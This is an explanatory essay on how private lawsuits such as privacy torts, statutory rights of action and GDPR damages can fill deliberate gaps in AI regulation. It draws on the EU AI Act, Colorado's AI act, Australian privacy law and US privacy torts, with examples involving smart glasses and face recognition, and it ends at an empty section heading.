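# Private lawsuits as a backstop to AI regulation with deliberate exemptions

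## What AI statutes leave out, and what a private lawsuit can do about it

Governments regulate artificial intelligence mainly through newer statutes written for AI and older data protection statutes that govern any handling of information about people. Legislators deliberately exempt some uses, such as national security, policing, research, and what private individuals do in their own households. Other harms go unregulated because nobody foresaw them or because no majority could agree on a rule. Where a regulator has no power to act, an injured person may still be able to sue whoever caused the harm, so private lawsuits can serve as a backstop to regulation. How well they work depends a great deal on the country, the harm and the defendant.

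In August 2026 Toluwa Omitowoju described how a man wearing Meta's AI-powered glasses had secretly filmed her. She found out when friends, and people she had not talked to in years, sent her the video. By then it had "probably over 200,000 views", she told CBS News in *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* (2026). The man had only her face, but with a little more software he could have found her name. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to the face-search service PimEyes and some other tools, and could use a stranger's face to find their name, phone number and home address. They did not release the code, but they tested it on some people without their knowledge, according to 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*.

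If a wearer in Sydney filmed a woman in Omitowoju's position, looked up her address, and stored the result on his own computer, she could complain to Australia's Privacy Commissioner. But the Commissioner would have no power over him, because the Privacy Act binds businesses and government agencies, not individuals. The Commissioner, Carly Kind, accepts this. In *Surveillance wearables*, she directs people in that position to "other legal means for redress", specifically a new Australian tort of serious invasions of privacy. The tort lets people sue a wearer who intentionally invades their privacy and causes serious distress, offence or harm.

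### Four kinds of omission

The omissions in these statutes fall into four kinds. This grouping is for convenience and is not a legal classification, and a single statute can contain several kinds.

One kind of exemption depends on the user or purpose. The wearer in Sydney is exempt because he is an individual. New Zealand's Privacy Act has a similar exception based on purpose, for people who collect information for personal or domestic reasons, unless the way they collect, use or share it would be "highly offensive". The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Commissioner sets expectations about smart glasses* tells a person filmed without consent that she can ask the wearer to stop, but that his recording her will "probably not be illegal". The EU's AI Act also exempts military and national security uses. The Texas Legislature did the reverse in its 2025 AI act, where the limit on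 identifying people from biometric data without their consent applies to governmental entities.

An exemption by threshold turns on size or seriousness. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act binds only the developers of the largest general-purpose models, as the lawyers Massey and Ferrier (2026), in *AI Regulation*, summarise it. Colorado measures seriousness by effect. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, duties attach only to technology that "materially influences" a "consequential decision", meaning one about a person's access to things like a job, a home, a loan, insurance or health care. The software's output has to be more than a trivial factor, and it has to affect the outcome. Advertising, search and content moderation are outside the definition. So is a general chatbot, provided that nobody markets or configures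 it for such decisions and that its acceptable-use policy forbids them. (A developer can therefore write part of its own exemption.)

The Colorado act also contains a duty that only a regulator can enforce. Suppose an employer's software scores a job applicant, the employer rejects her, and it never sends her the plain-language explanation that the act requires within thirty days. The employer has broken the law, but she cannot sue under the act because breaches are "enforceable exclusively by the attorney general". Whether the duty is enforced therefore depends on that office's priorities. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the bill, the attorney general must give the employer sixty days' notice and a chance to fix the breach, if it can be fixed, before taking action.

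The remaining gaps are areas with no rule at all. New Zealand has no AI-specific statute. The UK government has promised legislation for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but had enacted none by July 2026, when Massey and Ferrier surveyed the field. Some gaps are oversights, but many remain because bills failed. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills introduced in the American states in 2025 and almost 150 enacted. Legislatures also fill gaps, as Colorado's did when it passed a Chatbot Safety Act in May 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General. Other gaps are temporary. The EU has put off its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and, for systems embedded in regulated products, to August 2028, so nobody can rely on those duties until then.

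### Three kinds of suit

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money or a court order. In England, New Zealand and the United States, judges developed most torts, including negligence, the most familiar, case by case as part of the common law. Tort claims are useful to people harmed by AI because they can succeed even if no legislator ever considered AI. The judge asks whether the defendant's conduct fits a wrong the courts already recognise, or is close enough to one that they should extend it. Australia's Parliament created its privacy tort by statute, but claimants use it in much the same way.

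The next route is a private right of action, a provision in a statute that lets individuals, and not only regulators, sue over a breach of it. Here the claimant has no need to fit her complaint into an old wrong. She has to show that the defendant broke the statutory rule. The best-known example in AI is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), which requires written consent before a private company collects face or fingerprint data. Clearview AI built a face-recognition database out of billions of images that it copied from sites like Facebook, and a suit under BIPA and several other states' privacy laws ended, as Curl and Rozenshtein record, in a $50 million settlement. That case was a class action: one lawsuit for many people with similar claims. (The nearest English equivalent is the narrower "representative action".)

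Both routes are mostly useful against companies and individuals. Against a public body, such as a police force that scans faces in a crowd, the usual English route is judicial review, in which a court decides whether the body acted lawfully. The remedy is usually a declaration or an order rather than damages. An American claimant would more likely bring a constitutional claim, arguing for instance that the scan was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. The claimant could seek damages as well as an order, but officials have immunities that often defeat the damages claim.

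### Six hurdles

Whichever route she takes, a claimant has to find out that something happened to her, name a wrong that the courts recognise, show standing, prove cause, expect a remedy worth the cost of the case, and identify a defendant within the court's reach. Failing at any one of these ends the claim. Most potential claims probably fail at the first steps and leave no record.

Finding out is hard because the devices are discreet and the software leaves no mark on the person. Omitowoju learned of the film only because the man posted it. The New Zealand law lecturer Cassandra Mudgway (2026) points out in *Smart glasses* that the target of covert recording may never know unless someone discovers or shares the footage. The point is about New Zealand's stalking offence, but it holds for every civil claim too. A wearer who looks up a stranger's address and tells nobody is almost impossible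 to detect. People subject to automated decisions may find it easier to learn what happened. Colorado's act will require companies to give notice before using covered software, explain bad outcomes, and keep records for at least three years. Only the attorney general can enforce those duties, but an applicant could still learn from the notice and records of a possible discrimination claim under another law, and use them as part of the evidence.

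A claimant also needs a recognised wrong, and plenty of conduct that most people would call objectionable is lawful. The law professor Basu (2026) explains in *Is it illegal to make online videos of someone without their consent* that filming someone in public in the UK, even covertly, is not automatically unlawful. Some degrading clips may break no obvious rule when they are uploaded, before the threats or the stalking begin. New Zealand's intimate-recording offences cover nudity, sexual activity and filming beneath clothing, so a man who films a clothed woman at the gym for sexual purposes may commit no offence under them. A tort can be wider than a crime, but a claimant who cannot point to a criminal offence or a statutory breach must ask a judge to recognise the wrong at common law, and judges usually extend the common law only in small steps.

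Standing is the requirement that a claimant show a sufficient injury or interest before a court will hear the case. American federal courts require a concrete injury, while English courts require a "sufficient interest" for judicial review, which is usually easier to show. Surveillance is hard to challenge under such rules because most individual instances of it do little harm. Kind concedes that for most people the consequences of a stranger's recording would be "few, and mild", with the image sitting unused in a data centre, and argues that the larger harm is the combined effect on how people behave once anyone might be recording. Because that harm is not specific to any one person, a court that insists on a particular person with a particular injury may find that nobody before it can raise the matter.

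The claimant must also prove that the defendant's act caused her loss. With AI products, several parties usually contribute. In Basu's account of covert filming, the harm comes from a combination of the secret recording, strangers' ability to identify the woman, the platform's amplification and the money the clip earns. Each participant can blame the others. The same problem arises among the companies that train, adapt and use an AI model. Colorado's legislators anticipated some of this, and their act excuses a developer if an unaffiliated person modifies its product and so changes the intended use.

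Even a good claim may not be worth bringing. Litigation is expensive, and distress is hard to value in money. Court orders also come late, and copies of a clip keep circulating after a platform takes down the original. Class actions spread the cost over many claimants, and some statutes set statutory damages, a fixed sum per violation that claimants receive without proving the amount of their loss, but neither is available everywhere. Judicial review commonly offers no money, so advocacy groups often fund it.

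Finally, the claimant needs a defendant she can identify and the court can reach. Basu cites a BBC investigation into men based abroad who filmed women on nights out in London and Manchester. When the wearer is out of reach, the obvious alternative is to sue the company behind the device, since exemptions for private users do not generally extend to companies. In the European Data Protection Board's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities take the view that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to a wearer who shares a clip with one friend. They consider that it still applies to the maker of the glasses or the provider of a linked AI service, which is responsible in its own right where it decides why and how to process the data. The claimant then has a defendant who can be found and can pay, but this helps her much less if the glasses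 do all their processing on the device and the company never handles the footage.

### Silence by design

Where a statute deliberately leaves a gap, private suits might compensate the person harmed, change how developers and users behave, or set a rule for later cases. A suit can do one of these without the others. The Clearview settlement produced $50 million but, as an agreement between the parties, binds no other company. A successful judicial review may pay the claimant nothing but settle the law for every police force in the country.

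Changes in behaviour are the hardest to credit to lawsuits, because companies respond to other pressures as well. In June 2026 WIRED reported that Meta had put unreleased face-recognition code for its glasses, internally named NameTag, into an app that millions of people had downloaded. Meta described its work as exploratory (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). Meta removed the code within a day of WIRED's discovery, though no court had ordered it to (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). It may have acted partly from fear of a biometric privacy suit or entirely from embarrassment, and an outsider cannot tell which.

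When a statute has a gap, a judge can reason that the legislature never considered the harm, so extending an old tort to cover it contradicts no legislative decision. That reasoning is harder to apply to a deliberate exemption. If legislators weighed a use and decided that people should be free to engage in it, awarding damages takes away that freedom, and any competent defence lawyer will argue that the legislature meant the courts to stay out.

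That argument is sometimes right. Its strongest version is preemption, the rule that a higher law, such as a US federal statute, can displace state laws and state-law claims altogether. But an omission from one statute can also mean that the legislature expected another law to cover the matter. Australia left individuals out of its Privacy Act and then created a tort that lets their victims sue them. Colorado barred private suits under its AI act, but according to the official summary, the bill also sets out how fault is to be allocated, which would be odd if nobody was expected to sue under other laws. Failed bills are weaker evidence of what a legislature intended than either example, since a bill can fail because a majority opposed it or because the session ended. People also disagree about whether judges should fill a deliberate omission, even where they can.

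So a judge has to ask what each exemption was for. New Zealand's exception for personal use does not cover highly offensive conduct, which suggests that Parliament wanted to spare ordinary people the duties of a business, not to protect voyeurs. A tort claim against a voyeur is consistent with that purpose. The EU's AI Act exempts national security because the EU treaties leave it to the member states, so the exemption is poor evidence of how a French or German court should treat a private claim.

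## The EU AI Act: its exemptions and the liability law behind it

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, works mostly like a product safety law. It bans a few practices, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants, and obliges the makers of some other systems to disclose that AI is involved. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. Lighter ones fall on the deployer, who uses the system at work. Regulators enforce these rules with fines, none of which go to the people a system has harmed. Fines for a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025).

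The Act does not provide compensation for injuries, so when an exemption applies, an injured person loses only a regulator who can step in and, sometimes, a source of evidence. Whether anyone has to compensate her depends on other laws, which have exemptions of their own.

### What the Act itself offers

The Commission's first proposal gave no rights to people affected by AI systems, according to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024). Legislators added some during negotiations.

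Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces product rules. Unlike the GDPR, the Act does not expressly entitle the complainant to a decision. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, usually makes the Commission's AI Office the only enforcer for a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model. If a national authority refers a suspected breach to the AI Office, the Office must tell the authority within four months whether it will act, but the person who complained has no right to such an answer.

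Under Article 86 (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*), an applicant who is refused a loan on the basis of a high-risk system's output, for example, can ask the bank what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. According to *Recital 171*, the explanation should give her a basis for exercising her rights, so it could become evidence in a claim under another law. But the right to an explanation will probably have little effect until December 2027, when the high-risk rules that the omnibus delayed start to apply.

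The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 also lets consumer organisations approved by a member state sue on behalf of many consumers. The AI Act was added to the laws they can enforce this way, and the omnibus made that change apply from 27 July 2026. These organisations can seek an order to stop a practice, or compensation. The directive itself creates no right to compensation, so they can get it only where another EU or national rule provides for it. The directive also protects only consumers, which excludes a rejected job applicant or a man misidentified by the police.

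According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*, people affected by a banned practice can go to a national court, for instance for an injunction, but the Act gives them no express right to damages. National law may provide one. In Germany, anyone who breaks a statute meant to protect others owes damages to the person it protects, and a court could treat the ban on emotion recognition at work as such a statute. Whether courts will do so is unsettled, and the answer may well differ between the Act's duties.

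The legislators meant the Act to leave private claims intact. Under Recital 9, existing rights to compensation remain "unaffected and fully applicable". This greatly weakens the argument that the legislators meant omissions from the Act to keep the courts out. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, Article 7 requires it to consider how far existing law already provides effective redress. Claims for damages don't count as redress for this purpose, so the Commission cannot leave a use off the list because victims could sue for damages.

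### Where the money could come from

Article 82 of the GDPR is the nearest thing Europe has to a general right to damages for AI harms, because most AI systems that affect people process data about them. The claimant must prove that a company or public body broke the GDPR and that the breach caused her damage, which can include distress. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach alone is not enough, but that national courts may not require the damage to reach a minimum degree of seriousness. The Court has since held that Article 82 is meant to compensate, not punish, so a judge cannot raise an award to deter the defendant. Awards are small. After strangers scraped Facebook users' data, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that mere loss of control over one's data was damage, but suggested that about €100 might be appropriate, which is too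 little to justify a lawsuit on its own.

For physical injury, the main law is the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, which was disputed under the 1985 directive it replaces. Liability is strict, so claimants have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. They can claim for death, bodily injury, medically recognised damage to psychological health, damage to property not used only for work, and the loss or corruption of non-professional data. A privacy violation, discrimination or a purely financial loss is not enough on its own to support a claim.

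The directive also makes proof easier. Once the claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The AI Act's high-risk requirements look like such safety requirements, so a breach of them should help her. But the omnibus's preamble confirms that a provider who lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. (Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) For many older designs, claimants may therefore never be able to use a breach of the Act's requirements to establish a presumption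 of defect.

The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over most of the harms that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would not have created a new ground of liability, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could have presumed, unless the defendant showed otherwise, that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. The Commission still cited the proposal in a footnote to its guidelines of 4 February 2025, but a week later it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. One argument for dropping it was that the new product liability rules made a second directive unnecessary. That is reasonable for a patient injured by a surgical robot, but not for a rejected job applicant, who must now rely on her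 member state's tort or discrimination law to challenge a system that she cannot inspect.

### Research, open-source software and private use

The Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as testing and development before a system reaches the market. These exemptions are meant to protect freedom of science and support innovation (recital 25). Researchers may, for instance, study how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli, which the European Commission defends as a way to make later products safer. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt, so a city that tests face recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival must comply with the Act or use its special testing regime.

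An AI system can hurt people before anyone sells it. The exemption does not cover every unsold system, because a company that develops a system and uses it for its intended purpose has "put it into service", so the Act applies. Liability law partly repeats the exemption. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so a bystander hurt in an early test would have to prove negligence. The GDPR makes allowances for research but still applies, including its right to compensation.

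The open-source exemption matters less than the attention it gets. The case for it is that people who publish code for anyone to use and modify should not have to carry a manufacturer's paperwork. But it does not cover systems that are high-risk, that fall under a ban or that carry transparency duties, and what remains had almost no duties to escape. (A separate provision spares the makers of open general-purpose models some documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.)

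The Product Liability Directive has its own exemption for free and open-source software, but it applies only if the software is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that releases an open model as part of its business is therefore probably liable for defects, and a manufacturer that builds a volunteer's code into a commercial product is liable for defects in that code. Someone who downloads a volunteer's model, runs it herself and is harmed has no claim under the Directive. She can still sue the volunteer for negligence, but the volunteer may have neither money nor insurance.

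The Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the deployer's duties, which were designed for organisations. The system's provider must still meet its own obligations. The European Commission does not count crime as a purely personal activity, even when nobody profits from it. Its example of an exempt user is a householder who uses face recognition to watch his front door, even if he has to pass some of the footage to the police.

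The GDPR also exempts personal use, but more narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014) the Court of Justice held that filming the public street with a home camera is not a purely household activity. So if the householder's camera covers the pavement, he is exempt from the AI Act's duties but still bound by the GDPR, and a neighbour he identifies every morning could claim compensation. If it films only his own hallway, he is exempt from both laws, and a guest who objects needs a national privacy claim, such as one under Article 9 of the French Civil Code.

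The bans that the omnibus added, which start on 2 December 2026, raise a harder case. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A provider breaks the ban if such images are the system's purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Open-source systems are not exempt. But if a man at home makes such an image of a colleague and shows nobody, he may be outside the ban as a private user, unless national criminal law covers making the image as well as sharing it. The European Parliament and Council foresaw that people would want to sue and preserved national remedies for violations of image, privacy and dignity, so the colleague's claim against him does not depend on his status under the Act.

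### The filter for high-risk systems

An annex to the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Article 6(3) takes a system back out if it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. It has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications;
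- it improves work that a human has already finished, for instance by polishing the language;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, such as a teacher's departures from her usual grading, without replacing human review;
- it only prepares the ground for an assessment, for instance by translating documents.

A system that profiles people can never use the filter. The justification for the filter is proportionality, since a translation tool in a personnel department poses little danger.

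However, the provider applies the filter to its own product. It writes an assessment, which the authorities see only if they ask for it, and registers the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this registration. The legislators kept it but deleted two items from the form, including the short summary of the provider's reasons. Outsiders can still look up which condition a provider relies on, but not why it thinks the system meets that condition.

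The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would further limit self-exemption. A provider could not rely on a line in its terms of service excluding high-risk uses if its marketing and examples promote them. Colorado's act, by contrast, gives weight to a chatbot developer's acceptable-use policy. The filter could also be narrower than many providers expect, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The guidelines will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle how the Act should be interpreted.

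Liability law does not repeat this exemption, so a judge hearing a claim for damages need not accept the provider's classification. But the claimant loses information, because the Act's right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems. The GDPR gives a similar right where a decision is fully automated, and in the *SCHUFA* case (2023) the Court of Justice extended that category to a credit score on which the lender "draws strongly". An applicant who can show that an employer relied on a score in this way has therefore also shown that the exemption should never have applied, but this is hard to prove. If she suspects discrimination, EU equality law helps somewhat, since the employer has to disprove it once she establishes facts that suggest it.

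### Police exceptions to the face identification ban

The Act bans the police from identifying people in public by face in real time, except to search for victims of certain crimes or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to search for suspects of listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Recital 33 justifies these exceptions as cases in which the public interest outweighs the risk. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, and the exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law to permit them. The Act classifies searches of recorded footage after a significant delay as high-risk instead of banning them. Civil liberties groups that wanted a complete ban object that the cameras and databases installed for the exceptions will also be available for other uses.

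The GDPR does not cover police work of this kind, but a companion law, the Law Enforcement Directive, requires member states to compensate people for unlawful processing. A person scanned without the required approval therefore has a claim. If the police stayed within an exception, the scan was lawful and she has no claim under the directive, even though she was one of thousands of passers-by whom nobody suspected. Liability law here follows the exemption almost exactly, although a man arrested on a false match can still try suing for wrongful arrest under ordinary law.

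### The dispute over national security

Article 2(3) exempts from the Act any system marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation markets or uses it. Under Recital 24, military and defence systems are exempt because international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force, and national security systems are exempt because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Since the exemption covers only exclusive purposes, a company that sells a face identification system to both the police and an intelligence service must comply with the Act, although the intelligence service may then use the system without following it. Ordinary policing always falls under the Act, and so does the work of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies.

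Vogiatzoglou (2024) argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the exemption contradicts the case law of the Court of Justice, which interprets security exceptions to EU law narrowly. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about the bulk retention of communications data, the Court held that the national security exception covers only what the state does by itself, and that EU law applies once a government obliges private companies to take part in a field that EU law governs. The AI Act does not make this distinction. According to the European Commission, a private contractor running live face identification on an intelligence agency's instructions is also exempt.

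It is less clear whether this makes the exemption unlawful. *La Quadrature* establishes that the treaties do not require an exemption this wide, but the legislators may still be free to choose one for their own regulation, and they did so explicitly. The omnibus could have narrowed the exemption, but the amended text in *Article 2 Scope* keeps the same rule. Until somebody brings a case, the Commission and national authorities will decide how strictly to apply it.

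Vogiatzoglou reports that civil society organisations fear governments will abuse the national security exemption by stretching it to cover areas like border management. Governments have already invoked national security to avoid EU oversight of their use of Pegasus spyware. The Court leaves room for such abuse by defining a threat to national security as serious and present or foreseeable, and a threat to public security as general and permanent. A developer cannot apply that test in advance, when it puts a system on the market. However, few companies may want to build a version that only intelligence agencies can buy, and Vogiatzoglou suspects that the exemption will matter more as a show of power than in practice.

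Liability law covers more than the Act does when contractors help to put a person under surveillance. The GDPR also excludes national security, but the Court reads that exclusion strictly. If a telecoms company or other private firm collected the data, the GDPR may well apply to the firm's part and give the person a right to compensation. Against the agency itself, she would rely on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exclusion for national security. The Product Liability Directive has no military exemption either, so a civilian injured by a defective autonomous vehicle on an army exercise could sue its manufacturer. Claimants in both cases may struggle to get evidence, because the state will probably keep it secret.

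## The United States: four privacy torts and their use against AI products

Congress has never passed a general data protection law like the GDPR. A few states regulate biometric data, but Illinois is unusual in how freely its statute, BIPA, lets individuals sue. In most of the country, a person whose face a company scans without asking has to rely on privacy torts that judges developed in response to newspapers and cameras, or on older statutes about eavesdropping and unfair trade.

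### From an 1890 article to four torts

In 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, published *The Right to Privacy* in the *Harvard Law Review*. Contract law could protect someone who sat for a portrait, but not someone photographed by a stranger with one of the new snapshot cameras. Warren and Brandeis argued that judges could protect people in the second situation without inventing a right, because courts already stopped people from publishing others' private letters, even worthless ones. In *Prince Albert v. Strange* (1849) an English court had even stopped a publisher from circulating a description of etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for themselves. Ordinary property law could not easily explain that result, so Warren and Brandeis concluded that judges had been protecting privacy all along under another name. Their proposed right excluded matters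 of public interest and anything the person had published or agreed to have published.

State courts disagreed about whether to recognise a right to privacy. In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box* (1902), a company had printed a young woman's portrait on 25,000 flour posters without asking her. New York's highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three, and the majority suggested that it was up to the legislature to create such a right. The legislature did so a year later, but only for names and pictures used in advertising or trade. Georgia's Supreme Court recognised a right to privacy without any statute in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance* (1905), where an insurer had put an artist's photograph in an advertisement. Most states eventually sided with Georgia.

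In 1960 William Prosser, the leading American scholar of torts, reviewed more than 300 privacy decisions and found "a complex of four" torts. The intrusion tort covers prying into someone's private affairs, and the publication tort covers publicising them. The other two cover portraying someone in a false light and appropriating their name or likeness. Prosser also led the drafting of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and professors. The *Restatement* adopted his four categories, and most state courts have accepted at least some of them.

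A claimant suing for intrusion has to show that the defendant intentionally intruded, "physically or otherwise", on her solitude, seclusion or private affairs, and that a reasonable person would find the intrusion highly offensive. The defendant need not have told anyone what he learned. Under the publication tort, she has to show that the defendant gave publicity to a matter of her private life, that a reasonable person would find the publicity highly offensive, and that the matter is of no legitimate concern to the public. Publicity means telling the public at large, or so many people that the matter is bound to become public knowledge, so telling only her employer is not enough.

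Prosser tied intrusion to secluded places. His examples included a doctor's unqualified friend who watched a woman give birth, and people who eavesdropped on homes with hidden microphones. He reasoned that nobody has a right to be alone on a public street, and that a photograph taken there only records what any passer-by could see. The commentary in the *Restatement* keeps this rule, with a narrow exception for things a person keeps from view even in public, such as underwear. Courts have extended the tort slightly further. In *Nader v. General Motors* (1970), a case about the company's surveillance of its critic Ralph Nader, New York's highest court accepted that following someone into a bank could be an intrusion if the follower gets close enough to see which banknotes the person is withdrawing.

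The torts have achieved little even against the press, Warren and Brandeis's main target. The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), in *Right to personal privacy*, blamed this largely on the constitutional protection of a free press, since American courts rarely let privacy prevail over coverage of a newsworthy event in a public place. Neil Richards and Daniel Solove, in *Prosser's Privacy Law* (2010), also blame Prosser. They credit him with getting courts to take privacy seriously, but argue that his four categories stopped the law from developing and left it badly prepared for large-scale data collection.

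### Why the torts fit AI badly

Suppose a shop's cameras recognise a returning customer by her face, and software infers from her purchases that she is pregnant. She showed her face to everyone in the shop, so on Prosser's reasoning filming it was not an intrusion.

One reply is that no bystander could have matched her face against every earlier visit. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), when it held that police need a warrant to obtain a week of a suspect's phone location records, although anyone could have watched him on each journey. But *Carpenter* is about the Fourth Amendment and does not bind judges in tort cases. Some courts have independently relaxed the rule about places. California's Supreme Court held in *Sanders v. American Broadcasting* (1999) that a worker could sue a reporter who secretly filmed him in an office, even though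 his colleagues could see and hear him. That ruling helps people in semi-private places more than people on a pavement.

California has also passed a statute aimed at photographers who pursue celebrities. According to the ALRC, it covers the use of a visual or auditory enhancing device, such as a long lens, to capture personal or family activity that the photographer could not otherwise have recorded without trespassing, and a court can triple the damages. Even this wider rule protects only activity in a private place, so it does not help the customer in the shop.

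The torts cover the inference of her pregnancy less easily than the use of her face. In *Dwyer v. American Express* (1995), cardholders sued because the company analysed their spending, sorted them into groups by lifestyle and rented out the lists. An Illinois appeals court found no intrusion, because the cardholders had voluntarily handed over the information by using their cards. The court thought the company had created the value of the lists by compiling them. An AI system that infers a pregnancy from shopping, or an illness from someone's typing, works in much the same way, since the company derives the sensitive fact from data that is harmless and freely given. The publication tort does not help either if the shop keeps the inference to itself or sells it to a single advertiser.

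If she joined the shop's loyalty scheme, she may also have consented. Consent defeats all four torts if it covers what the defendant did, so much of the argument in these cases is about how a reasonable user would have understood the company's terms. Companies do best when their terms describe the practice, even briefly, and worse when they promised the opposite. In *In re Facebook Internet Tracking Litigation* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let an intrusion claim go ahead partly because Facebook had suggested to users that it would not track them after they logged out.

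Plaintiffs must also meet the "highly offensive" test. A chain of lamp shops asked customers for their postcodes at the till, then used the postcodes to get their home addresses from a data broker and send them advertising. In *Folgelstrom v. Lamps Plus* (2011), a California appeals court called this "routine commercial behavior" and dismissed the case. The test depends on what people are used to, so it becomes harder to meet as a practice spreads, and the first company to scan faces at its front door takes a larger legal risk than the tenth.

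Even if she wins, she can't get statutory damages under the common law. A jury has to decide how much to award for her distress, and a customer who never noticed the camera may have felt none until she learned about it. So lawyers usually bring such cases as class actions.

### Standing and arbitration

Large class actions usually end up in federal court because a 2005 statute lets defendants move most of them there if the claims total more than $5 million. Claimants there must also satisfy the federal rule on standing, which the Supreme Court has tightened twice.

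In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), Thomas Robins claimed that a people-search website had wrongly described him as a wealthy married man with a graduate degree. Federal law requires companies that compile reports on consumers to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, and lets people sue for statutory damages if they do not. The Supreme Court held that a claimant must show a concrete injury, not just a breach of the statute, and that judges should ask whether the injury closely resembles a harm for which courts have traditionally allowed people to sue.

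The jury in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) awarded more than $60 million to a class of 8,185 people. The credit bureau TransUnion had flagged them as possible terrorists and drug traffickers because it compared only their first and last names with a government list. But it had sent only 1,853 of the misleading files to outside businesses during the period at issue. The Supreme Court compared the other 6,332 files to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a drawer. It held that the people in those files had no standing to claim damages over them, even though TransUnion had broken the law in the same way.

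A faceprint, the numerical template that software computes from a face, looks a lot like a letter in a drawer if the company stores it and never shares it. Claimants reply that collecting it was the injury, and the Court did list intrusion upon seclusion among the traditional harms. Lower courts have divided over nearly identical facts. In *Rivera v. Google* (2018), a judge in Illinois dismissed a BIPA suit over face grouping in Google Photos because the plaintiffs had shown no concrete injury, Perkins Coie, a law firm, reported. Less than a year later the Ninth Circuit held in *Patel v. Facebook* that making a face template without consent invades a person's private affairs, and let a similar suit continue. (A dismissal for lack of standing does not always save the defendant. State courts can have looser rules, and Google later agreed to pay $100 million in an Illinois state court to settle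 the claims over Google Photos.)

Since *TransUnion* the Ninth Circuit has become stricter. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025) it found that a woman lacked standing to sue after Microsoft's software recorded her clicks and mouse movements on a pet supply website, because she had not shown anything like the highly offensive intrusion that the tort requires. So the highly offensive test can now decide whether a court hears the case. Claimants also have to be specific, which is difficult when only the company knows what it collected. A federal judge in California dismissed a suit alleging that Google's AI assistant Gemini tracked private emails, chats and video calls, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*, because the plaintiffs had given too few details about which data Google accessed or what harm might follow. They may file an amended complaint.

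Many companies' terms also require users to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator instead of to court. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that AT&T had charged them about $30 in sales tax on a phone it advertised as free. California's courts would have refused to enforce the ban on class actions in their contract, but the Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 preempts such state rules. Few people will arbitrate over $30, and a customer who does and wins sets no precedent. The public may never hear of the case.

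Some law firms counter arbitration clauses by filing thousands of arbitrations at once, because the company must pay a fee for each. After more than 75,000 users of its Echo speakers filed claims, Amazon dropped the arbitration clause from its terms of service in 2021.

Bystanders are usually in a better position here, because they have not agreed to any terms. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that arbitration clauses accepted by parents did not bind their children, who had sued Amazon over recordings its voice assistant Alexa made of them. This may be one reason lawyers have started to build cases around people who never bought the product. In the litigation over Meta's glasses, the plaintiffs have added claims for bystanders, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*.

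### The doorbell suits of 2026

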